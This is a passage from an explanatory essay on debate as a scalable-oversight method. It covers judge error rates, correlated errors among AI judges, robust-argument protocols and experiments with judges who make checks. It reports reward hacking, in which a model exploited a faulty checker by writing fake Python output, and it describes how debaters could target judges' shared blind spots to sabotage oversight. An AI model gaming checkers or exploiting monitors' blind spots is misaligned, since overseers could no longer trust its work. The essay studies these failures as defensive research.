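The main difficulty is that ε depends on which set of questions it is measured over. Irving distinguishes the *natural* distribution, the questions people normally get, from the *induced* distribution, the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. The error rate can be low on natural questions but very high on induced ones, because trained debaters can concentrate on the few questions that people get wrong.

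Experiments on training with faulty checkers show how fast this can happen, even without an opponent. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums with decimals and built known flaws into the checker. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 of training, it accepted nearly every wrong answer the model gave. With a near 0 and b near 1, the margin had almost vanished, and the model stopped improving.

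Another checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write what looked like Python code and then an invented result, and its real accuracy fell almost to zero. The trick always succeeded, while an honest attempt at the sum could fail, so a + b was above 1 for a model choosing between them. Egashira and colleagues also found that such a collapse can start from a very low rate of wrong acceptances, so measuring that rate beforehand doesn't predict the collapse.

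Random errors are far less harmful. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) inverted all the test results for a random 20% of the groups of programs a model wrote in training. On average, the model ended up within one percentage point of a model trained on correct results. But they redrew the errors each time the model attempted a problem, so it had no fixed weakness to learn. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of related studies, finds that random errors mostly delay learning, while wrong acceptances that the model can exploit make it plateau or collapse. The review also finds that systematic errors the model cannot trigger do limited or gradual damage.

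So it would be better to measure ε on the induced distribution, which developers can at least sample by recording what their trained debaters ask. The measurement is valid only for those debaters as currently trained, because they may ask different questions after further training.

### How Wei Dai objected

The cryptographer Wei Dai raised two objections in a comment on Irving's post. He asked how anyone could decide what ε should be. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but many important questions have no source of true answers to compare with people's answers.

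Irving replied that there are roughly two ways to choose ε. For some questions, the usual answers can be compared with more accurate ones from a team with more expertise and time, which gives a rough estimate of ε. This requires knowing the relevant distribution of questions, which he called hard. The other option is to set ε by what the developer can tolerate. The developer raises it until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lowers it a little. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing", and it is a large concession, because a value chosen that way reflects how much interference the debate can withstand, and people's real error rate may be higher.

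Dai's other objection was an analogy that replaces the human oracle with one that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, which no ordinary algorithm can do in general. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops, and ε is a fraction of all programs. Bob can overrule every answer that bears on this program, because those answers concern a tiny share of all programs. Alice then can't win unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply dealt only with the choice of ε.

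The analogy does seem relevant to debates about ordinary subjects. Suppose questions about passports make up one in 100,000 of the questions people normally get, and ε is one in 1,000. Bob can then overrule everything anyone believes about passports and still have 99% of his allowance left. Any specialised subject has the same problem. Measuring ε on the questions that arise in this debate would stop Bob from doing that, because passport questions would be a large share of them. But we would then have to assume that people are nearly always right about the questions the debaters have chosen, which is much harder to believe. Irving's post doesn't offer a way to avoid both problems.

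### Several checkers with the same blind spot

An obvious response to systematic errors is to ask several different checkers, which works very well if their errors are independent. In the earlier example, a majority of three independent checkers, each wrong on 2% of questions, would be wrong on only 0.12%.

The benefit shrinks quickly when checkers make the same mistakes. If the errors of n equally accurate checkers have an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as reliable as that of

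n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent checkers. With ρ = 0 this is n, and with ρ = 1 it is 1 however many checkers there are. For anything in between, the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

The measured correlations between AI judges' errors are high. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy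 independent judges would have reached.

Better models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each picked the better of two responses 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.94 to 0.97, for panels made from copies of one Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, nine votes are equivalent to 1.05 independent votes.

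The effect on a debate is larger than these figures suggest, because the debaters search for the shared mistakes. The table continues the illustration with three checkers, each wrong on 2% of questions, and lets both sides search 100 leaves. The middle row uses the correlation of 0.56 and assumes a standard statistical model of shared errors (the beta-binomial).

| Errors of the three checkers | Majority wrong on | a and b after the search | Margin |
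|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.12% | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 1.8% | 0.83 | −0.66 |
| Identical | 2% | 0.87 | −0.73 |

Adding two checkers turns a debate that rewards lying into one that strongly rewards honesty if the checkers' errors are independent, but makes almost no difference if their errors are as correlated as those Hossain and colleagues measured.

Mixing very different models helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open ones, and the eleven together were equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six alone. They also warn that the average correlation can be misleading. When errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. A debater could learn to target that group.

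Letting judges deliberate doesn't reliably help either. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave AI judges true or false background beliefs and let them deliberate after reading a debate. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge who alone had the correct answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the correct one only 18% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of varied judges. The debaters argued for fixed, assigned statements, so these results describe average cases, not cases where a debater targets the panel's weaknesses.

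### When every leaf is right and the total is wrong

Shared flaws are also a problem when the checker makes no mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a hypothetical AI agent that writes ten research papers, each giving evidence that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave.

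A made-up example shows how much weaker the evidence is when papers share a theory than when they are independent. Suppose the risk of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the model is safe than if it is scheming. Ten independent papers bring the risk down to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose the papers share a theory, and after reading them there is still a 10% chance that it is wrong, which would make the papers worthless and leave the risk at 50%. The overall risk is then about 5%, roughly 3,000 times higher.

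Debaters could go through the papers in this evidence one at a time, and the checker could correctly confirm that each was competent and favourable, even though Alice had made a mistake in combining them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that current oversight protocols have no good way to handle this, because they assume that the parts are straightforward to recombine. In debate, the parts are steps in a deductive argument, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways. Groups of papers can also share a dependency that doesn't show up between any two of them.

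Bob could attack the shared theory, if he notices it. The judge would then have to decide how much the ten papers depend on it, which is a difficult judgment and not a leaf claim that anyone can look up. Using fewer papers simplifies the dependencies, but then someone has to trust whoever selected the papers. The paper traces shared flaws to the agents' common weights and training data, to biases that human reviewers share, and to methods used throughout a field.

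### What the debate safety case assumes about judges

Buhl and colleagues assume in their 2025 safety case that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". These are the queries that trained debaters produce, so a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that the assumption holds.

Buhl and colleagues suggest supporting it with trial debates. In mathematics and similar fields, researchers can compare people's verdicts with known answers, though the results may not apply to fields without known answers. In those fields, researchers can look for familiar biases but may miss unfamiliar ones. They also say it is hard to know how low systematic error must be. The condition a + b < 1 is only a minimum, because it makes honesty the better-rewarded strategy but doesn't limit how many wrong answers the trained system will still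 give.

A judge's error rate on the same question can also vary with circumstances. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or under someone's influence, and that manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. A debater can't make a judge tired at will, but it can choose its style of argument, which may influence the judge.

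In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much rhetorical tricks sway human judges. They had AI models write debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a strong first impression. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. If only dishonest debaters used such tricks, a and b would each rise by about 0.09 and the margin would fall by 0.17, which is enough to reverse the incentive for a weak judge but not for a good one. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so the figure doesn't describe a typical bad argument. Training would also select for effective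 tricks, probably more thoroughly.

Buhl and colleagues respond to the problem partly by limiting their system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, where they expect less moral and emotional bias, though they think reasoning errors will remain. A year later, three of the four co-wrote *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which argues that alignment research is full of tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. That makes the assumption look harder to defend in the area where they most want to use it. Buhl and colleagues also suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased, which is close to Irving's rule.

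The safety case allows for imperfect judges and some remaining errors. It assumes that a hostile system chose each error to do the most damage, and rests on the claim that sabotaging research from inside a sealed datacentre would take more bad actions than the error rate permits. If that rate is 0.1%, an agent that takes 10,000 actions between resets will take about ten bad ones, so sabotage must require clearly more than ten for the argument to hold. If the debaters have found a blind spot that raises the rate to 5%, the agent can take about 500 bad actions.

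## Proofs about arguments that survive some wrong checks

If a conclusion depends on one leaf claim, a liar only has to find one question that the checker gets wrong. Lying is harder when the conclusion holds unless a large share of the leaves are false, because the liar has to get many false claims past the checker. In October 2026, Li and colleagues based a debate protocol on this difference.

One example is the claim that a statistical assumption is justified, which the judge will accept if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 are, so Alice is lying about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random for the judge to check, and he has about a 1 in 4 chance of hitting a lie even if he doesn't know which ones are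 lies.

If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single lie is enough to turn a minority into a majority. Checking one of the 50 at random would find the lie only 2% of the time, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of catching it. Under Li and colleagues' rules, he doesn't have to, because Alice loses for offering an argument that depends so heavily on each paper.

### Bob samples instead of accusing

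The debate runs as follows.

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into sub-claims, and says which of these are true. A rule that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as majority vote, turns her list into an answer. If that answer isn't the one she gave, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the answer is to errors in her list. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend what she said about it by splitting it again.
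4. After a fixed number of levels, the judge checks the leaf claim they have reached. Alice wins if the checker agrees with her.

To deal with obfuscated arguments, the protocol requires Bob to understand how the pieces of an argument fit together, but not to know which piece is false. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a 600-digit number is prime. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters may know that she is wrong. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and states that none of the ranges contains one. In older protocols, Bob would have to say which range does, and for a number that long this may be beyond any existing computer. Under the new rules, he can point out that one error among the ten would overturn her conclusion, and if the limit is 4, she loses immediately.

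The measure of sensitivity is called *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. A *block* is any set of sub-claims for which the conclusion would change if Alice were wrong about all of them and right about the rest. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ, which can't be negative. The weights in every block must add up to at least 1, and subject to that he makes the total as small as he can:

ρ = minimum of Σ tᵢ, where tᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and Σ tᵢ over the members of B is at least 1 for every block B.

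This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Bob then picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she got wrong form a block, so their weights add up to at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

In the example with 66 papers, every block contains at least 17 of them. Bob gives each paper a weight of 1/17, so the weights total 66/17, or about 3.9. The table applies the same definition to other arguments.

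| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 of the 66 | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | Any one of the 50 | 50 |
| Ten steps are all correct | Any one of the ten | 10 |
| This particular case is a counterexample | That one | 1 |
| None of these 1,000 cases is a counterexample | Any one of the 1,000 | 1,000 |

A high ρ means that a liar can hide a decisive error among many claims that look equally important.

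### Sixty-four runs and a million leaves

Each time the debate moves down a level from a false claim, the next claim is also false with probability at least 1/ρ. After d levels, the judge checks a false leaf with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ.

With ρ = 4, three levels and 99 sub-claims at each split, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. One run of the debate uses one check and catches a lying Alice with probability at least 1/64. At that minimum rate, 64 runs catch her only about 63% of the time. Reaching 99% takes 293 runs, and so 293 checks, which is still a tiny fraction of the number of leaves.

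Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If every split in the tree has sensitivity of at least ρ, a judge who wants to be right with probability 1 − δ needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ checks. In the example, 99% reliability requires at least 63 checks. The bound holds even if an honest Bob helps the judge and both can read the entire tree. However they divide their attention, some block of leaves gets very little of it, and a liar can put her false claims there.

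The proof of this bound treats the oracle as a black box and every leaf as a separate question, so a debater can learn about a leaf only by asking the oracle about it. If Bob already knows where the lie is, he can expose it with one check. Real debaters probably fall between these two cases, because they often suspect that a particular part of an argument is weak.

That knowledge matters most when every part of an argument has to be true. For such arguments, ρ equals the number of parts, so ρᵈ equals the number of leaves and sampling saves no work over checking every leaf. In the earlier debate about how many primes there are up to a billion, each split produces two counts, and both have to be right. Over thirty splits, Bob would need about 2³⁰, or 1.1 billion, runs to find the error once if he picked at random, but only one run if he could count primes.

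### What changed since prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* introduced the idea of restricting Alice to arguments that tolerate small errors. In its protocol, Bob (the estimator) gives a probability that each of Alice's sub-claims is true. Alice (the prover) picks one sub-claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and they continue from there. She earns points when his estimates are inconsistent in the direction she predicted, and in the last round the judge's check shows how far off he was.

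This lets Bob respond to an obfuscated argument without saying where the flaw is. Suppose one of q sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each has a 1/q chance of being false. Alice can't exploit this, because whichever sub-claim she picks is probably true and Bob's estimate for it is only slightly wrong.

For an honest Alice to win, her argument has to be *ρ-stable*. This means that if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors tend to occur together. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which left an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined the project later, found and corrected it. The corrected condition is equivalent to a fractional block sensitivity of at most ρ.

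The newer protocol, by Li and colleagues, therefore handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate with a stronger guarantee. It rewards honesty on each question, while prover-estimator debate does so on average over many questions. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best estimates also depend on which Alice he faces, so a developer would have to retrain Bob several times for every change to Alice. In the newer protocol, each debater has one honest strategy that works against any opponent.

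Bob also has less to compute. In prover-estimator debate, the bound on his computation contains a factor of 2³𐞥, because he has to represent every combination of true and false sub-claims. For 99 papers, this factor is about 10⁸⁹. In the newer protocol, he finds the weights for a majority vote by dividing 1 by 17, although a complicated rule for combining sub-claims could require a hard calculation.

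A Bob who samples at random can also be less capable than Alice, because he doesn't need to know what she knows. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving said that their protocol does require Bob to know this, and that he may be unable to defend himself if Alice is a much stronger model.

Both protocols reject an unstable argument even when its conclusion is true. Buhl and colleagues treat this as a loss of usefulness, since the system then gives no answer rather than a wrong one.

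### A checker that is wrong once in a hundred

Li and colleagues define a leaf as true if the oracle accepts it, so an honest Alice with a stable argument always wins. If the checker instead wrongly rejected 1% of true leaves at random, she would lose 1% of her runs.

Whether this matters depends on how the judge combines the runs. Li and colleagues don't give a rule, but they write that repeated runs will catch any incorrect answer with high probability. This follows from their theorem only if the judge rejects Alice's answer after a single loss. Under that rule, an honest Alice wins all 64 runs with probability 0.99⁶⁴, so the judge rejects her answer 47% of the time. Over the 293 runs needed to catch 99% of liars, the judge rejects an honest Alice's answer 95% of the time.

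This is a strange result for a protocol about robust arguments. One mistake by the checker is enough to defeat Alice's case, even though her claim about the 66 papers would still be true if she were wrong about 16 of them.

When the errors are random, the judge can correct for them by repeating any check that goes against Alice and ruling against her only if three checks in a row reject the leaf. A true leaf has a one in a million chance of being rejected three times, so an honest Alice loses about 0.03% of the time over the whole series. A false leaf now has three chances to be accepted, but if the checker wrongly accepts it 1% of the time, the judge needs only 302 runs instead of 293, and most runs still take a single check.

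Repeating the check does not correct systematic errors, but a different and more expensive checker may help. An honest Alice would face about three rejections in 293 runs, and an expert could review each one. The expert would never see false leaves that the first checker had accepted, so this method can correct only wrong rejections.

The judge could also run the debate many times and count how often Alice loses. If the checker makes both kinds of error 1% of the time, an honest Alice loses 1% of her runs and a lying Alice loses about 2.5%. Telling these rates apart with 99% reliability takes about 1,500 runs. The judge also has to know the checker's error rate quite accurately, because if it were actually 2.5%, an honest Alice would lose about as often as the judge expects a lying one to.

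Counting losses also works less well if the debaters can influence which leaves the debate reaches. A liar who avoids every true leaf that the checker would reject loses only about 1.5% of her runs, all of them on her lies. If an honest Alice can't avoid such leaves and they make up 2% of her tree, she loses more often than the liar. The tolerable rate of wrong rejections is therefore roughly 1/ρᵈ in the worst case, which shrinks quickly as the debate gets deeper.

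In training, a developer can skip the combined verdict and reward each run separately. The model then wins 99% of runs if it is honest and 97.5% if it lies. In general, honesty's advantage equals its advantage in a single leaf check divided by ρᵈ, which is 0.98/64 here. This advantage is positive but so small that the model would need many debates to learn from it.

### One prover and a random sample

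Bob mostly picks at random in this protocol, so the judge may not need him. *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026) explores this possibility because debate needs two equally capable models, at least one of which argues for the truth, and a developer may not be able to arrange that.

A judge can't always do without Bob. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved this for computations that query a random oracle, a black box whose answers follow no pattern. For any t, there are t-step computations that no judge can verify using a number of queries that grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the judge can question the prover at length, and even if the prover has limited computing power.

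The survey example shows why. Changing a single answer can switch the count between odd and even. With a million answers, a lone prover can falsify one at random, and a judge who checks half of them will miss the lie half the time. Debate avoids this only because Bob can point to the false answer.

The impossibility result doesn't apply if the computation tolerates errors. *How to Avoid Debate* calls a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change, even if those changes affect later questions. A single prover is enough for such computations.

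1. The prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. She sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that she can't alter it later.
3. She gives a cryptographic proof that the computation, run with the answers on this list, produces the output she claims. This step doesn't involve the oracle.
4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, has her reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle. If any answer differs from hers, the judge rejects her claim.

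With ε = 1%, the judge makes 200 checks, whether the computation involves ten thousand questions or ten million. If more than 1% of the prover's answers are false, the chance that the sample includes none of them is at most 13%. If no more than 1% are false, robustness guarantees that her output is still right. The published theorem gives a looser limit of 1/2 on the chance of accepting a false claim, and repeating the protocol lowers that limit. The guarantee assumes that the prover can't break the cryptography. A version without that assumption needs more checks when later questions depend on earlier answers.

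The rule in the last step has the same weakness as the debate protocol's rule. If the checker gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, an honest prover has an 87% chance of failing at least one of 200 checks. The judge can fix this by tolerating some mismatches, if the checker's error rate is well below ε. When the computation is 5% robust and the checker errs 1% of the time, about 250 checks are enough to distinguish with 99% reliability between honest provers and those who falsify more than 5% of the answers.

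The proof also relies on robustness in a step where a wrong assumption is more dangerous. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob notices when Alice's argument is too sensitive, and she loses. Here nobody tests whether the computation is robust. If the literature splits 49 to 50 against a claim, a lone prover can reverse the result by changing one answer and will probably get away with it. Wrongly assuming robustness therefore lets false claims through, whereas wrongly assuming stability in a debate only makes the judge miss some true ones.

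### One question to a polynomial

*How to Avoid Debate* reduces the number of checks to one when the oracle's answers are values of a low-degree polynomial over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements). In that case, the computation doesn't have to be robust. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so comparing them at one random point almost always reveals any difference.

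The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes her questions and another, F, that encodes the answers. If she is honest, F(u) is the oracle's answer to G(u) for every u. The judge picks a random u, gets F(u) and G(u) from her, and asks the oracle the single question G(u). For a million questions, a polynomial of degree 100 and a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, a false F passes with probability below one in 10³⁰.

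A person can't usually answer the question at G(u), because G(u) is almost always a point between the original questions, and no English sentence corresponds to it. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests databases as a better fit, since anyone can extend a table of entries to a low-degree polynomial. But computing the extension at a random point generally requires combining every entry, so someone the judge trusts has to do this. The polynomial also reproduces any false entries, such as the outdated passport page.

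Low-degree oracles show that the lower bound of Li and colleagues depends on treating the oracle as a black box. Li and colleagues suggest that relaxing this assumption might lead to better debate protocols, but they doubt that the classical methods can work for human judgment, because those methods would more or less require reading the code that implements it.

### From the oracle's answer to the true one

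Most theorems about debate guarantee only that the verdict agrees with the oracle. Robustness partly closes the gap between the oracle and the truth. If a computation is ε-robust and the oracle answers at most a fraction ε of its queries wrongly, the output is the same as it would be with true answers. This holds even if the errors are systematic or an adversary chose which answers are wrong.

The oracle's errors and the prover's lies both count toward the share of wrong answers the computation can tolerate. If that share is 5% and the oracle is wrong on 2% of answers, the judge has to make sure that the prover has falsified no more than 3%. This takes 67 checks, compared with 40 if the oracle made no errors.

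*How to Avoid Debate* has the judge and the prover start from a fixed computation, so the prover can't choose her questions freely. The limit on the oracle's errors applies to the questions in that computation, which matters because debaters tend to seek out the questions a checker gets wrong. A developer could estimate the checker's error rate on the computation's questions beforehand by sampling them. But someone must be able to write down the whole procedure, and the paper leaves open how to handle tasks that people can't specify.

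In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice invents her decomposition as she goes, so she can look for subjects where the checker is unreliable. With 66 of 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, a false conclusion requires at least 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 false leaves, and the checker has to accept nearly all of them for the lie to be safe. A few isolated mistakes by the checker would not be enough, but a mistake that affects many leaves might be, such as wrongly trusting a statistical method that thousands of them rely on.

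The Bali argument gets no help from any of this, since it depended on a single web page about passports.

### The price of decisive facts

Li and colleagues consider the restriction on sensitive arguments natural. When every piece of evidence rests on fuzzy human judgment, they think people should be very suspicious of an argument that would fail if one piece changed. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a chain of 50 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, is entirely right only 61% of the time.

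Mathematical proofs are the obvious exception, because a single wrong step invalidates them. Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that such proofs are "out", along with other arguments whose errors can accumulate. She added that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having the debaters prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and debate only the rest. That seems sensible, because the case for distrusting long chains of argument depends on their steps being fuzzy. But it doesn't help with non-mathematical arguments that depend on one small detail, such as a misplaced comma in a contract.

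Under the definition of Li and colleagues, a correct argument that rests on a single counterexample is the easiest kind to defend, even though it depends on one fact. Its ρ is 1, since Bob knows exactly where to look and can find the error if the counterexample is false. Adding one decisive premise to other evidence also raises ρ only slightly. If Alice's case requires the 66 papers and also a particular reading of the question, ρ rises from 3.9 to 4.9.

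This partly addresses a concern in AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* that most real computations will contain at least one unstable point. Its example is an early step that spells out what the question means, where a mistake would ruin everything after it. The protocol can tolerate a few such points if Bob gives each one enough weight, but it can't correct the verdict if the checker is wrong about one of them.

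*How to Avoid Debate* is much stricter because the judge samples all the answers equally. If one answer out of 10,000 is decisive, ε has to be below 1/10,000 and the judge needs more than 20,000 checks, which is more work than running the whole computation.

A debate takes more resources when it depends on many decisive facts, so the protocol handles claims that a flaw exists more easily than claims that there are none. The claim that a program has a security hole in line 212 has a ρ of 1, while the claim that none of its 10,000 lines contains a hole has a ρ of 10,000 if Alice argues for it line by line. Developers who want to know whether something is safe usually care about the second kind of claim. They can still have Bob look for a hole and argue that it exists, but his failure to find one is evidence of safety only if he is good at finding holes.

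Redundancy, such as taking the majority answer of several people, can make a fragile argument robust against independent errors. Brown-Cohen and Irving described a similar construction that uses many independent pieces of evidence. However, the corrected definition of stability also covers errors that occur together, and under that definition voting makes the argument slightly less stable. If three people read each of 1,000 contract clauses, the ρ of the claim that every clause is sound rises from 1,000 to 1,500. The share of wrong answers needed to overturn the conclusion also stays tiny, because two wrong readings of one clause are enough. AISI warns that people's biases are highly correlated, both between judges and over time, so this worst case is plausible.

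A better remedy is to find a different argument for the same conclusion. If the 600-digit number really were prime, an honest Alice who argued range by range would lose, just as the liar did. She could instead use the Miller–Rabin test, which tries a number against many possible test values. An odd number that isn't prime fails for at least three quarters of them. If Alice claims that her number passes for all of them, at least three quarters of her answers would have to be false for the conclusion to be wrong, so ρ is only 4/3.

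Barnes thinks something similar may have happened in her experiments with human debaters. The honest debaters ran into obfuscated arguments, and she thinks they could plausibly have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thinks it is easy to find counterexamples, where the debaters know something but have no compact, stable argument for it. One problem *How to Avoid Debate* lists for future work is finding out which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough.

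## Experiments with judges who can make a few checks

In the protocols described so far, fixed rules determine which claim the judge checks and what follows from the answer, but in a free-form debate the judge has to work out both. AI judges have not been very good at this, and in several experiments they did slightly worse with one or two checks than with none.

### A few questions about invented continents

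The first such result came from the experiment with the three invented continents, in which every question required combining several facts. One question asks whether a blockade strengthened or weakened a state called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy. The blockade strengthened the Compact, which had to learn to smelt iron and soon produced more iron than it had ever produced bronze. The debater defending the wrong answer argues that the switch to iron was costly and that the Confederacy kept control of the passes.

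Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the full text and argued for opposite answers, making three statements each. The experimenter ran three debates per question, 318 in all. Another copy of Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Llama 3 8B each judged every transcript. The table shows the share of debates that the dishonest debater won, by the number of checks the judge could make.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
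|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% (39 debates) |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not run |

With no checks, the 70B judge picked the liar in 6 of 318 debates, although its only information about the continents came from the debaters. With two checks, it picked the liar in 30.

The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with them. In about 60% of the 70B judge's cases, the judge had asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the recorded answer was "no". In about 80% of the 8B judge's cases, the judge had asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received a "yes", and concluded that the dishonest side had the better argument.

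The 318 debates provide less evidence than 318 independent debates would, because the three debates on each question share the same facts and the same wrong answer and so tend to be easy or hard together. If all three always went the same way, there would in effect be only 106 debates. By a rough calculation, the 70B judge's rise from 1.9% to 8.8% is unlikely to be chance even under that assumption, but the 8B judge's biggest rise could be. The 8B judge's rise at one check could easily be chance even if all 318 debates were independent. The perfect score at 20 checks is also weak evidence, because 39 independent debates would contain no wins for the liar 5% of the time even if the liar's true win rate were 7.4%.

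### What remained after the bugs

The software had a bigger problem. Maiorino's *Testing failure modes of debate-style AI control schemes* reports a series of follow-ups with the original experimenter, beginning with an audit of the code. The program had recorded every "not addressed" as a "no", and it had garbled almost every question before it reached the checker. The two researchers withdrew their conclusions about why the checks did harm, so the 60% and 80% figures above are weak evidence. The "no" about the Directorate's undisputed penalty may have been a correct "not addressed" that the program turned into a refutation.

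They fixed both bugs and reran the judging on the same debates. Checks still hurt, but about half as much. Later runs used new debates and other judges.

| Run (2026) | Debates and judges | Checks | Rise in error, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, reanalysed | 318 debates | A few | 7.2 (4.6 to 10.2) |
| July | Same debates, bugs fixed | A few | 3.4 (1.3 to 5.9) |
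| August | New debates, several judges | 2 | 3.9 (2.2 to 5.7) |
| September | August's debates, two judges | 1 | 3.8 (1.8 to 5.8) |
| Final | 1,070 new questions, seven recent judges | 1 | 0.77 (0.43 to 1.10) |

The August run also had a bug. Each judge was supposed to see every debate twice, with the correct answer in a different position each time, but the program left it in the same position. Checks raised the error rate by 1.4 points when the correct answer was in one position and by 7.7 points when it was in the other. With the two positions weighted equally, the rise is 4.6 points. In a comment on *Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes*, Satoshi Kawasaki went through the correction and calculated that the rise would stay above zero if swapping positions had the same effect in every debate. If the effect varied a lot between debates, Kawasaki's bounds are too loose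 to rule out a rise of zero.

For the final run, Maiorino used recent models. At first they made so few errors without checks that the plan's stopping rule applied. He reports that he continued anyway, with a more lopsided contest in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 argued the honest side against Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 answered the judges' questions. The seven judges were wrong 4.34% of the time with no checks, 5.11% with one, about 4.55% with two and 4.29% with six. Only the increase with one check was statistically significant.

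Even that rise is uncertain. A filter was supposed to block questions that simply asked for the answer, but about one in ten of the questions it let through broke or may have broken this rule. If such questions reversed the verdict in only one session in 400, the rise would disappear. Maiorino calls the rise suggestive and concludes that the harm is small for strong judges and mostly affects weaker ones.

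That reading seems fair, although the September run doesn't fit it well. In that run, one check raised the error rate of Qwen3.8, a very large model, by 5.3 points. The error rate of the older and smaller Llama rose by 2.3 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the final run, Claude Haiku 4.5 made about 70% of all the errors that judges made without checks, so the average for the seven judges depends heavily on one weak judge.

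The final run also included judges who could read the whole text about the fictional world. They were wrong 0.59% of the time with the text alone and 2.41% of the time when they also had the debate. So the debate helped only the judges who couldn't see the text.

### Why information can make a judge worse

It's odd that a check should hurt, because a judge can always ignore the answer. If the judge knows how often the checker is wrong, and changes its verdict only when the answer makes the other side more likely to be right than its current choice, the check can't lower its accuracy on average. So the harm has to come from how the judge uses the answer.

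Take the 70B judge without checks, which was right 98.1% of the time. That amounts to odds of 51.6 to 1 in favour of the side it believed. Now suppose it checks one of that side's statements and the checker answers "no". Suppose also, with invented rates, that this happens 10% of the time when the side is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. The "no" is then seven times likelier if the side is wrong, so the odds fall to

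51.6 / 7 = 7.4 to 1.

After one "no", the judge should be less confident but keep its verdict, which is 88% likely to be right. A second "no" on an unrelated point would still leave the odds very slightly in favour of the same side. A judge that switches sides after one "no" will be wrong in 0.981 × 0.10 + 0.019 × 0.30 = 10.4% of debates, more than five times as often as if it had never asked.

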